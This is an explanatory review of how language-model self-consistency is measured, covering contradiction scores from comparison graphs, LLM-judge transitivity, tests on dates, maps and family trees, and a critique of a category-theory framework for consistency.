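In-degrees don't determine the minimum number of changes. In the example, every event has an in-degree of 2 for both Model 1 and Model 6, but Model 1 needs two changes and Model 6 needs three. Model 1's drawing has two identical loops on top of each other, and reversing one produces Model 6's drawing. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the in-degrees of a tournament determine exactly those properties that stay the same when a loop is reversed, which don't include the minimum number of changes.

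Ties can also cause problems. Model 1's in-degrees are all equal, so the sorting method could produce any order. Two arrows would point backwards in the order A, B, C, but four would in the order C, B, A, giving a score of 133%.

The possible error has a limit. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, study the same calculation as a way to combine votes into the single ranking that disagrees with them as little as possible. In their more general version, each pair of candidates has two weights that add up to 1. Two answers per pair fit this description, since the share that puts A before B can be 0, ½ or 1. Sorting by in-degree gives at most five times the minimum disagreement, a result that Ghosh and colleagues credit to Coppersmith and colleagues. Phung and Hamel extend it to problems in which some comparisons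 are fixed in advance, as they are when part of the order is trusted context.

So the exact score is at least a fifth of the score from sorting by in-degree, and the error rate is at least a tenth of the in-degree score. An in-degree score of 50% means that at least 5% of the answers are wrong. If 50% were the exact minimum, at least 25% would be wrong. The error rate may well be far higher than either figure, but the score alone can't establish that.

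### Placing the items on a line

The second method that Lin and colleagues use gives each item a position on a number line. For every answer that puts item *i* before item *j*, it adds the penalty

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of the two items. There is no penalty if *j* is at least one unit after *i*. The penalty is 1 if they are in the same place and grows steadily as *j* moves further in the wrong direction. The total penalty is called the energy.

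The items start at random positions between 0 and 1. If a new item is on the wrong side of one already placed, the method moves it to the other side, at half the distance. It then uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each item a short way in the direction that reduces the energy. When the items have settled, their positions give an order, and the score again comes from counting the answers that contradict it.

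An arrangement with the lowest energy doesn't always have the fewest contradictions. For Model 1, the three penalties around the loop add up to at least 3, because the positions cancel out, and each penalty occurs twice, so the lowest possible energy is 6. Placing A, B and C at 0, 0.5 and 1 reaches that minimum, and two answers contradict that order. Placing C, B and A at those positions gives the same energy, but four answers contradict the order. Nothing in gradient descent favors the first arrangement. Lin and colleagues report that the energy fell quickly and then stayed stable, which shows that the items had settled but not that the number of changes was as small as possible.

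This can explain why three of the published energy scores for DeepSeek-V2-16B, a fairly small model from 2024, are above 100%. The highest is 112.11%, for the birth dates of recent historical figures. With 20 people, that is 213 divided by 190, so 213 of the 380 answers contradicted the order the method chose. If the model answered every question, only the other 167 would have contradicted the reverse order, for a score of 87.9%. Sorting by in-degree did better still, with 64.36%.

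In other cases the energy method did better. For o1-mini's east-west comparisons of US cities, sorting by in-degree gave 4.7%, or about nine changes, while the energy method found an order that required only five. The graph score was therefore nearly twice the true minimum, or more. Since every order gives an upper bound on the minimum, a simple improvement would be to run both methods, reverse each order as well, and report the lowest of the four counts.

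### Do the two methods confirm each other?

Lin and colleagues compared the two sets of scores and found a correlation of 0.982 overall and at least 0.93 in every column they considered comparable. This shows that the methods largely agree about which models are more inconsistent. Lin and colleagues also take it as confirmation that both methods work, but both are approximations, and neither was compared with the exact minimum. If both methods always gave double the right score, the correlation would still be 1.

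The methods also aren't fully independent. While all the items are within one unit of each other, gradient descent moves each item in a direction that depends only on how many arrows point to it and how many point away from it. Sorting by in-degree uses the same information, so the two methods may make some of the same mistakes.

Two published figures for DeepSeek-V3 can't be measuring the same thing. Both are for north-south comparisons on a fictional map, where the prompt gave each place's position relative to a central one. The 
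main results report 43.68%, while the energy method gives 0%. An energy score of zero means that some order fits every answer, and sorting by in-degree would have found that order and also given zero. The 43.68% may be an error rate, because the prompt had fixed the places' locations.

In a better test, Lin and colleagues took the true order of the US states, reversed some of the arrows at random, and ran the energy method on the result. The method recovered nearly the right order when few arrows were reversed, and its error grew almost in proportion to the share reversed, up to about 30%. This supports the method for scattered mistakes. But random reversals don't test how it handles mistakes that follow a pattern, as might happen if a model misreads negative longitudes and gets many east-west comparisons backwards.

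### Preferences and model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, for example by asking which of two summaries is better. These verdicts can also be drawn as arrows. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning with Logic* with ten models from 2023 and 2024 on three tasks: choosing the more coherent summary, choosing the more relevant document for a search, and putting events in order.

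The limits on the error rate apply to preferences only if there is a true ranking, and there may be none if two summaries are good in different ways. A loop still matters, because no ranking can represent the judge's verdicts, and the winner may depend on which comparisons the developer runs.

Liu and colleagues measure transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance separately. Transitivity means that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They measure it as the share of up to 1,000 random sets of K items in which the judge's preferences contain no loops, and call this s_tran(K). Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same item when the prompt reverses their order. In the terms used above, it is 1 − d/(number of pairs). Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the verdict correctly flips when the question is reversed, such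 as from "which is better?" to "which is worse?"

When every pair has been compared, checking every set of three is enough to show whether there are any loops. Suppose the arrows run from A to B to C to D and back to A. If the arrow between A and C points to A, then A, B and C form a loop. If it points to C, then A, C and D form one. When some comparisons are missing, a loop of four may contain no loop of three, so larger sets must be checked too.

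A transitivity score should be compared with the score expected from random guessing. Five items form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of verdicts. Only 120 of these match a ranking of the items, so a judge that guessed at random would pass about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues put the number of possible sets at 2ᴷ for K items, which can't be right, because five items would then have only 32 possible sets, fewer than the 120 rankings.

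When they answered directly, the models scored between 68% and 97% for transitivity on sets of five, well above the rate for guessing. But some were close to chance on commutativity. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 95.1% for transitivity on the summaries but only 59.9% for commutativity, where guessing would give 50%. The transitivity score must leave out conflicts between the two orders of a pair, since otherwise nearly every set of five would have contained one. If a tester always listed the items in the same order, a judge that always chose the first one would be perfectly transitive. A bias can therefore look like good judgement, which makes a transitivity score hard to interpret without the commutativity score.

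Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. On the summaries, transitivity fell from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek's model and from 88.3% to 42.6% for Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text leads a model to apply different standards to different comparisons. These models predate those trained specifically to reason, so the result may not hold for current judges.

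Random variation probably causes some of the intransitivity. Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers to the same question and found that models whose answers varied more also tended to be less transitive.

PairS, a method for ranking texts, relies on the judge being transitive. It uses merge sort, which saves time by comparing only some of the pairs and inferring the rest. Liu and colleagues argue that more transitive judges produce better rankings, and point out that Phi-3-mini produced better rankings than GPT-3.5-turbo despite agreeing slightly less often with people. But the difference was small: their correlations with human rankings were 0.339 and 0.335. Mistral-7B was more transitive than either and had the lowest correlation of the five models tested, 0.277.

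They also found that averaging over both orders of each pair helped most when the judge had low commutativity. Phi-3-mini gained the most in this comparison, 4.1 points, and its commutativity was listed as 46.9%, the lowest of the five. However, their main results give 66.9% for what seems to be the same measurement, which would weaken the pattern.

Liu and colleagues tried to train a more consistent judge. They took human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of them at random to imitate careless labelling. They then ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and replaced the labels with those implied by the ranking. When every item has the same number of comparisons, this gives the same order as sorting by in-degree. A Llama-3-8B model trained on the repaired labels scored 95.4% for transitivity, and one trained on the noisy labels scored 91.9%.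 The two models agreed with people about equally often, at 70.1% and 70.3% respectively. Repairing the labels didn't improve negation invariance, but adding comparisons with the question reversed raised it from 60.8% to 87.9%.

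## What did the tests on dates, maps and family trees find?

Lin and colleagues tested twelve language models from 2024 and 2025, and all of them contradicted themselves on at least some questions. The best models contradicted themselves on only a few per cent of answers about real dates and places. Several smaller models did about as badly as random guessing on some sets.

### Real dates and places

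The dated items came in three sets of 20: books, films and other works released between 2000 and 2009; older historical figures, such as the Norman poet Wace; and recent figures, such as Steve Jobs. The places were 20 US cities and 51 states, a count that presumably includes Washington, D.C. Each prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis and a final answer, chosen from "before" and "after" for dates and from the four diagonal directions, such as "northeast", for places.

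The table gives inconsistency scores for seven of the models, as percentages rounded to one decimal place. Places have separate scores for east-west and north-south comparisons.

| Model | Works | Older figures | Recent figures | Cities (E-W / N-S) | States (E-W / N-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
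| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 82.4 / 59.4 | 89.7 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 / 75.1 | 79.5 / 79.0 |
| Random guessing (estimate) | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 / 82 | 89 / 89 |

The last row estimates what random answers would score if we sorted the items by in-degree. It is below 100% because sorting picks an order that fits even random answers slightly better than chance. Llama-3-8B's east-west scores are almost exactly what guessing would produce, although the model did much better on north-south comparisons of the same places.

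DeepSeek-R1's score of 3.68% on the works means that 7 of its 380 answers contradicted the order found by sorting. The questions themselves may explain some of these contradictions, because twenty works released over ten years must include at least ten pairs from the same year. A model that knew only the years would have to guess which work in each of those pairs came first. The test asks about each pair twice, so the model would contradict itself on about five of the ten.

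Ten of the twelve models had higher scores on the older figures than on the recent ones. Historians are unsure when many medieval people were born, so a model's training data may have included several dates for the same person, and the model may have given a different one each time.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

Lin and colleagues also made up a map of 20 places and a family tree of 11 people, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Three prompts described the map: one gave the coordinates of every place, another gave each place's position relative to a central one, and the last gave only the step from each place to the next. To compare the third place with the fifteenth using the last prompt, a model has to add up twelve steps. The table gives the scores as whole percentages.

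| Model | Coordinates (E-W / N-S) | Central place (E-W / N-S) | Chain of steps (E-W / N-S) | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 73 / 72 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 26 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51 / 59 | 31 / 44 | 81 / 74 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 30 | 62 / 44 | 76 / 77 | 69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63 / 73 | 61 / 59 | 70 / 81 | 9 |

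GPT-4o did better than o4-mini on the release dates of works but far worse on the chain of steps. This suggests that contradictions can come from poor recall in one model and poor multi-step reasoning in another, and a single score can't distinguish these causes.

The family-tree scores are error rates, not measures of contradiction, because the formula that Lin and colleagues use counts wrong answers when the prompt determines every answer. Some of the wrong answers did contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1 answered that E was Z's great-grandfather and also X's grandmother. Both answers were wrong, and they can't both be true because one makes E male and the other makes E female.

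Eleven people form 110 ordered pairs, but every published family-tree score is a multiple of 1/102, so the test probably left out eight pairs. The 31 permitted answers include no word for great-uncle, which is what C is to G, so some pairs had no valid answer. If 102 is the right total, o4-mini got two answers wrong (1.96%), DeepSeek-R1 ten (9.80%) and GPT-4o fourteen (13.73%).

Even a perfect reasoner might have missed a few questions, because the ten premises leave some relationships open. For example, D is W's father and A is X's mother, but W and X are full sisters only if we assume that D and A had both daughters together. With scores as low as two errors, a few ambiguous questions could make a large difference. Results may also depend on how the family is presented, as *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) reports for models' kinship reasoning in a newer test on synthetic families.

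By the same formula, the map scores should also be error rates, but Lin and colleagues probably used the contradiction formula instead. An error rate over 380 answers could be any multiple of 1/380, but more than half of the published map scores are multiples of 1/190, as contradiction scores would be. Most of the others fit neither scale, probably because some answers were missing. Several models also scored between 70% and 84%, which is close to what guessing would give on the contradiction score, while guessing between two directions would give an error rate of only 50%. For most models, the map scores also closely follow the energy method's scores.

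DeepSeek-V3 is the main exception. With coordinates given, it scores 51% and 59% on the two axes in the main results, but 10% and 12% with the energy method. The exact energy scores, 10.08% and 11.76%, equal 12/119 and 14/119, which suggests that they cover only about 63% of the pairs. The gap may therefore come from missing answers rather than from a difference between errors and contradictions. Missing answers could also explain the model's scores of 43.68% and 0% on the version with a central place, where the energy scores seem to cover 111 pairs.

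Qwen3-235B's results are also hard to explain. It made only nine mistakes on the family tree, fewer than DeepSeek-R1, but it contradicted itself heavily when the prompt included the coordinates of every place. A fault in running the model or extracting its answers could produce this pattern. Lin and colleagues don't discuss it, and they left both of their Qwen3 models out of the energy scores.

### Where the contradictions came from

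Lin and colleagues read individual responses and found several causes of inconsistency. Models sometimes gave different dates for the same event, or were biased towards answering "before" rather than "after". When asked how A relates to B, they sometimes worked out how B relates to A, then didn't reverse the relation in the final answer. Lin and colleagues didn't count how often each cause occurred, so we don't know which matters most.

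They blame the poor east-west scores on negative numbers. Longitudes in the US are negative, and a model may wrongly place −91° east of −82° because 91 is larger than 82. But a model that always made this mistake would reverse the whole map, with a 100% error rate and an inconsistency score of zero. The mistake creates contradictions only if the model makes it in some comparisons but not others. Llama-3-8B's near-random scores would fit a model that got the direction right about half the time.

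A larger study of comparisons found that the order in which a question names its items strongly affects the answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They asked about each pair in both orders and with six wordings, and separately asked for the numbers, such as each river's length. They then built sets of questions that independently varied the order of the items, their fame, their association with words such as "longest", and the accuracy of the model's own numbers.

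The order of the two items was the strongest of the three superficial cues for every model. The smallest Qwen3 model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. A bias like this makes a model contradict itself when the two items swap places, so it could explain much of the inconsistency that Lin and colleagues found in small models.

### Noticing contradictory premises

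In another test, Lin and colleagues gave models a made-up map whose descriptions couldn't all be true. A chain of 19 steps fixes the positions of 20 places, so a twentieth step can conflict with the rest. The researchers asked how two places were related but allowed the model to reply "INCONSISTENT" instead.

Across 380 samples, o4-mini detected the contradiction 98.95% of the time, o1-mini 91.32%, DeepSeek-R1 58.42%, DeepSeek-V3 38.16%, GPT-4o 15% and Llama-3-8B 9.47%. The models ranked in broadly the same order on the chain of steps, which makes sense because both tasks require adding up many steps.

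The test has no control for false alarms. A model that replied "INCONSISTENT" to everything would score 100%, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often the models gave that reply to maps that were consistent. Since 20 places form exactly 380 ordered pairs, all the samples may also come from a single map. The score would then measure how often a model noticed one particular contradiction, and might differ for an easier or harder one.

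### Repairing the answers

The simplest repair is to sort the items and reverse every answer that contradicts the resulting order. Lin and colleagues did this for the US states and drew maps from the orders. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, with some states slightly out of place. Qwen2-7B's map looked close to random, even though the repair had removed all the contradictions from the model's answers.

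To make the answers true as well as consistent, the researchers checked some comparisons against the real map and used transitivity to correct others. GPT-4o's east-west order of the 51 states needed 14 true comparisons from the map and 3 deductions, and the other 1,258 comparisons were left unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 needed 6 true comparisons, and o1-mini needed 27.

These numbers make the repair look easier than it would be in practice. In each round, the procedure finds the state furthest from its true position, which requires knowing the true order of all the states. Anyone who knew that order wouldn't need the model's answers. The procedure also corrects a record of the answers and leaves the model unchanged, so the model could give the same contradictory answers again.

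Lin and colleagues then tried to make two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, more consistent by training them on the date of each event and the position of each place. They used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They report how much each inconsistency score changed, from which we can calculate the starting score. In most cases it is far below the score in their main results. All figures in the table are rounded percentages, and those for places average the two axes.

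| Model and set | Facts right, before → after | Inconsistency before, implied | Inconsistency before, main results | Inconsistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, works | 15 → 80 | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, older figures | 10 → 55 | 19 | 26 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B, recent figures | 65 → 90 | 19 | 27 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, cities | 85 → 100 | 30 | 54 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B, states | 27 → 96 | 33 | 56 | 33 |
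| Qwen2-7B, works | 0 → 10 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Qwen2-7B, older figures | 5 → 15 | 35 | 56 | 44 |
| Qwen2-7B, recent figures | 40 → 65 | 32 | 50 | 44 |
| Qwen2-7B, cities | 75 → 80 | 26 | 51 | 42 |
| Qwen2-7B, states | 35 → 61 | 29 | 47 | 42 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that inconsistency generally rose. Using the implied starting scores, it rose clearly for Qwen2-7B and barely changed for Llama-3-8B. But using the scores from the main results instead, it fell in nine of the ten rows. Lin and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, so we can't tell from this test whether the training made the models more or less consistent.

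After training, Llama-3-8B got every city's position right but had an inconsistency score of 33% when comparing cities. If it had recalled each position and compared the numbers correctly, it would have scored zero. Even slightly wrong positions would give a consistent order, as long as the model recalled the same ones every time.

Lehmann and colleagues tested models they hadn't trained on the facts and found the same gap between producing numbers and using them. Ranking items by the numbers a model gave was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare the items directly. Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but less accurate comparisons.

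Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and brought their comparisons closer to their own numbers, but many comparisons still disagreed with those numbers. Lehmann and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found that a model often seemed to pick an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

### Newer models

Lin and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025, and no independent replication appears to have been published. The closest newer evidence on dates comes from *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, in which Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models to put whole lists in order instead of comparing pairs, so an answer couldn't contain a loop. But any list in the wrong order still contradicted dates the model had already given, because the researchers first asked it for the year of every item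 and kept only the items it dated correctly.

GPT-4.1 always ordered two 20th-century events correctly. It got lists of five entirely right 45% of the time and lists of ten 10% of the time, but it never got a list of twenty entirely right. Even with twenty events, though, it put about 94% of the pairs in the right order. The same pattern held when the events were mostly many decades apart, so close dates can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

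Reasoning made a large difference on lists of US presidents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort, made no mistakes on lists of up to 43 presidents. For Claude without extended thinking and GPT-5 at minimal effort, the share of perfect lists fell sharply as the lists grew, much as it did for GPT-4.1. The presidents are a famous sequence that a model can recite and then filter, and Claude did roughly that in its reasoning in one trial. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman didn't test the reasoning models on the list of 20th-century events, which would have been harder.

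Newer models also produce loops when they judge quality instead of facts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often a model's verdicts on three long answers to the same question formed a loop. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, compared with at least 25% for random verdicts.

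## What does category theory add to such a test?

Lin and colleagues present their inconsistency score as an application of category theory, but they tell readers unfamiliar with the subject that they can skip that part. For comparisons of dates and places, the theory adds little to the test. A consistent set of answers is an order without loops, and the rule that makes a loop a contradiction has to come from outside the theory. Category theory is more useful for describing different kinds of test, including tests of computer code, in the same terms.

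### Objects, arrows and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows. Suppose again that three events happened in the order A, B, C. The events are the objects, the arrow f: A → B means "A is before B", and g: B → C means "B is before C". Whenever one arrow ends where another starts, the category must contain a single arrow that combines them, called their composite. Here the composite is g ∘ f: A → C, which means "A is before C". The expression g ∘ f is read from right to left, so f comes first.

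Arrows must also obey two axioms. The identity axiom requires each object to have an arrow to itself that changes nothing when we combine it with another:

f ∘ id_A = f = id_B ∘ f.

No event is before itself, so the identity arrow can't mean "before". We can instead read every arrow as "is the same event as, or is before". The three events then have six arrows, three between different events and three identities.

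The other axiom, associativity, concerns three arrows in a row. If we add a later event D and an arrow h: C → D, then

h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f.

Composition must be associative, meaning that we get the same arrow from A to D whichever pair of arrows we combine first. This is automatic in an order, because there is never more than one arrow from A to D. When several arrows join the same objects, we have to check it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), a paper on measuring language models, defines a category of five objects and fourteen arrows by giving its full composition table, then uses the rules in the table to show that associativity holds.

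A functor F is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and composites:

F(id_x) = id_F(x) and F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f).

A functor between two orders is a map F that preserves order, meaning that if x is no later than y, then F(x) is no later than F(y). For example, suppose A happened in 1969, B in 1991 and C in 1997. Mapping each event to its decade is a functor. B and C both map to the 1990s, so the arrow between them becomes the identity arrow of that decade.

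### Answers as arrows

Lin and colleagues treat each of a model's answers as an arrow. They call a model relationally self-consistent if, whenever it affirms f: A → B and g: B → C, there is an arrow from A to C that equals the composite g ∘ f and agrees with it in meaning. A model that affirms f and g but rejects g ∘ f does not meet this definition.

If a model fails, they replace its answers with a "self-consistent proxy category", an approximately minimal adjustment that keeps or corrects each answer so that the full set satisfies the axioms. There may be several proxies. In Model 1's loop (A before B, B before C, C before A), reversing any one comparison gives a consistent order, so A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally close to the model's answers.

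A "reality-alignment functor" compares a model with the world. It maps the model's version of each object to the real object, and each of the model's relations to the true relation. A model is aligned with reality if such a functor exists and preserves identities and composites.

For events in time, the proxy category is just the order that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the order used for the inconsistency score. The functor is just an order-preserving map that sends each event to itself. If the model's order and the true order both rank every event, such a map exists only when the two orders are identical. Alignment with reality therefore means that every comparison is right once the contradictions are removed. Of the three proxies for Model 1, only A-B-C meets this condition.

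### A loop can be a valid category

Model 1's loop doesn't break the axioms of a category. We can draw nine arrows, one from each event to every event, including itself. Where one arrow ends and another begins, the two combine into the single arrow from the first one's start to the second one's end. Every event has an identity, and associativity is automatic. This structure is called a preorder. If we read the arrows as "at the same time or before", it describes three simultaneous events, which is possible.

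The meaning of "before" makes the loop a contradiction, because if C is before A, then A can't be before C. The axioms describe how arrows combine, but not when one arrow rules out another. Lin and colleagues add this by requiring the composite to be "semantically consistent" with the model's answer, but they don't define that phrase.

We could easily close the gap by adding the rule that two different objects never have arrows in both directions. With at most one arrow from any object to another, this rule turns a preorder into a partial order, and Model 1 fails. But the rule isn't right for every relation. If the question is whether one person was born in the same year as another or earlier, three people born in 1950 should produce a loop. The researcher has to know what the relation means before deciding whether to add the rule.

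A model can satisfy the axioms without having learned anything, which is another reason not to read much into them. In *On the Power of Foundation Models* (2022), Yang Yuan, who also worked on the inconsistency score, shows how to build a category from a language model and points out that a model with random weights yields a valid category too.

### When two relations can combine in more than one way

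A category needs exactly one composite for each pair of arrows in which the second starts where the first ends. Lin and colleagues list the compositions that a consistent model must respect, but one of them, northeast followed by northwest, has two possible results, "NE or NW". If A is northeast of B, and B is northwest of C, then A must be further north than C, but it could be to the east or west.

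Their experiments avoid the problem by using a separate diagram for each axis. On the north-south diagram, "north of" followed by "north of" always gives "north of". On the east-west diagram, A and C are both east of B, so the two arrows don't meet end to end, and the model may put A on either side of C.

Family relations are harder to separate in this way. Your father's son may be your brother, your half-brother or you. This ambiguity didn't affect the kinship test, because Lin and colleagues scored the answers against the correct ones and never checked compositions.

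In a relation algebra, composing two relations can give a set of possible results. James Allen's 1983 system for time intervals has 13 basic relations and a table of the possible results for each pair. Suppose one meeting starts before a second and ends during it, and the second starts before a third and ends during it. The first meeting may then end before the third starts, end exactly when it starts, or overlap with it.

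Another option is the category of sets and relations, known as Rel. Its objects are sets, and an arrow from A to B is any collection of pairs (a, b). The composite of R: A → B and S: B → C is

S ∘ R = {(a, c) : for some b, (a, b) is in R and (b, c) is in S}.

Composing two relations always gives exactly one result, because a single arrow can include several possible answers. On a map, northeast followed by northwest gives the relation "further north than", which includes places due north, northeast and northwest. A consistency test would then check that the model's direct answer is among these possibilities, not that it matches a single predicted answer.

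Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, choose Rel for a similar reason: prompting a model, running it and interpreting its output can each have several results. They compare two routes from a person's situation h to a set of claims about the world. On one route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a language model and interprets its reply. Their condition is

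P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim reached through the model must also be available through the texts. They count any other claim as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

A condition like this is easier to meet than equality, and it doesn't guarantee consistency. A model that makes no claims would pass. Floridi and colleagues also let the human route include incompatible readings, so if reliable sources disagree about when the Norman poet Wace was born, a model that gives one date in one answer and another in the next would also pass.

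Category theory yields a stricter condition for ambiguous prompts. If several situations could lead people to type the same words, the safe claims are the ones that hold in all of them. This is the largest set of claims guaranteed to be true whatever the person meant, but it may be nearly empty for a very vague prompt.

### A functor to reality always exists

A functor from the model's category to the real one is easy to find if we place no conditions on where the objects go. We can send every event in the model to the real event A and every arrow to A's identity arrow. This preserves identities and composites for any model. Lin and colleagues give the example of a consistent but useless model that places every country at the North Pole. Even that model has a functor to the real map, such as one that sends every country to Norway.

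Model 3 would still pass if we required different objects to go to different places. It got every comparison backwards, and its answers fit the order C, B, A. If we send its C to the real A, its B to the real B, and its A to the real C, every arrow maps to a true relation. This works because any two orders of three events have the same structure.

The definition avoids both cases by requiring each object to map to its real counterpart and each arrow to the true relationship. Under these requirements, looking for the functor just means checking each comparison against the true order, as an ordinary benchmark would.

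### What the shared vocabulary offers

These objections don't change the scores that Lin and colleagues report. They state that the rest of their paper relies only on the concept of self-consistency, and their calculations use ordinary diagrams of points and arrows.

The framework's main benefit is that it lets researchers describe dates, places and families in the same terms. It also separates two easily confused questions. Researchers test whether the answers are consistent with each other by finding the proxy category, and whether they match the world by finding the functor. The framework also encourages researchers to compare whole sets of relations, whereas a benchmark would mark one answer at a time.

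But researchers can arrive at similar tests without category theory. Chen and colleagues require that a compound question and its parts get matching answers. This rule is also about composition, but they state it without mentioning categories.

Category theory contributes more when it is used to decide which questions to ask. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, uses categories to define tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method identifies the words and grammatical rules used in a set of training stories, then considers every other story that the same words and rules can produce. A model generalises in this sense if getting the training stories right guarantees that it gets all the others right too. This specifies precisely which unseen stories belong in the test.

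Duneau used the approach to compare small models based on quantum circuits with small neural networks. The two kinds of model scored within 5% of each other on two of the tests, but differed by at least 10% on the test of systematicity, which involves recombining known parts. All these tests measure accuracy on new material rather than agreement between answers.

*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) uses functors to study which differences a learner must ignore to generalise. Accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. For example, a learner that has seen a noun only as the subject of a sentence may have to treat subjects and objects as alike before it can interpret the same noun as an object.

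Categories are less suited to questions that combine several answers at once, because an arrow has only one starting point. *Operadic consistency* (2026) uses operads for such questions, since an operation in an operad can have many inputs.

### Does next-token prediction rule out consistency?

Lin and colleagues also suggest that category theory explains why models contradict themselves. They write that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) "naturally forms a forward-directed language category", which lacks the "backward edges" needed to enforce consistency. They make this suggestion in one sentence and offer no theorem or experiment to support it.

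The idea probably comes from Yuan, who asks what a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, could do with unlimited data and computing power and no training error. Yuan builds a category from a language model. Its objects are texts, and two texts count as the same object if they leave the model in the same internal state. A text X has an arrow to a text Y if adding tokens to X can bring the model to the state it would reach after reading Y. For example, "Paris is" has an arrow to "Paris is in France", but there is normally no arrow back, because adding words can't remove any. Adding nothing gives the identity arrow, and adding one string after another gives composition.

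Yuan uses this framework to determine which tasks a model could perform. A prompt can make the model solve a task only if the task is "representable", meaning that the arrows from some single object to all possible inputs match the answers. If a model has learned only to tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, nothing guarantees that a prompt could make it recognise what the image shows. Fine-tuning, which trains a small extra network on labelled examples, doesn't have this limit if there are enough data and computing power. Yuan also proves a result about transferring structure from text to images, to explain how a model can represent an avocado-shaped chair that isn't in its training data.

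These theorems are not about contradictions between answers. Yuan concludes that training produces a "consistent category", but "consistent" here means that the category satisfies the axioms, and a model that answers in loops can also satisfy them.

The suggestion about backward edges seems to mix up two categories. Category theory leaves the choice of objects open, as *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (2025) notes before choosing tokens. Yuan's objects are texts, while the objects in the consistency test are events, places or people. The lack of arrows from longer texts to shorter ones is therefore not evidence about whether a model will put three events in a loop. In the diagram of a model's answers, a backward arrow is a contradiction, so a consistent model has none.

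Lin and colleagues may have meant that a model can't revise what it has already written, but that doesn't make consistency impossible either. A model that writes one token at a time would still be consistent if it had a different date for each event, always recalled that date, and compared the dates correctly.

Some results in the same paper also count against a strong version of the claim. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini predict tokens too, yet both scored zero for inconsistency on two versions of the fictional map. This doesn't refute the more cautious claim that full consistency "may be inherently difficult", since both models still contradicted themselves on the release dates of works. But that test relied on recall, and a model that remembers dates poorly would do badly on it regardless of the direction of its arrows.

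A narrower claim is that models need room to draft an answer and correct mistakes before giving a final one. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 provide a partial test, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model and trained R1 to reason at length. R1's inconsistency scores were about half of V3's on works (3.7% against 8.4%) and older historical figures (9.5% against 18.5%), but the two models had identical scores on US cities and states. This fits the idea that extra reasoning helps with some questions, but the comparison is imperfect because the prompts asked every model for a step-by-step analysis, so V3 also wrote some reasoning before it answered.

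Training is a more plausible source of difficulty. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching each piece of text, but doesn't directly penalise it for contradicting an answer it would give elsewhere. Lin and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of limitations, suggesting that models may need new architectures or specialised training tasks to be both consistent and accurate.

### Translating code as a functor

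*CatCode* (Lin, Yao and Yuan, 2024) uses category theory to design a different kind of test. It treats each programming language as a category, and English descriptions of code as another. An object is the set of all programs that give the same output for every valid input, so two programs that sort a list in different ways belong to the same object. An arrow is an edit that turns one program into another. Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable, are arrows from an object to itself.

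A correct translation from Java to Python is then a functor, because it should map each program to one that behaves the same way. Describing a Java program in English is another functor, and writing Java from the description is a third. Lin, Yao and Yuan tested two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 from 2022 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They used CodeGeeX, a model specialised in code, only for translation.

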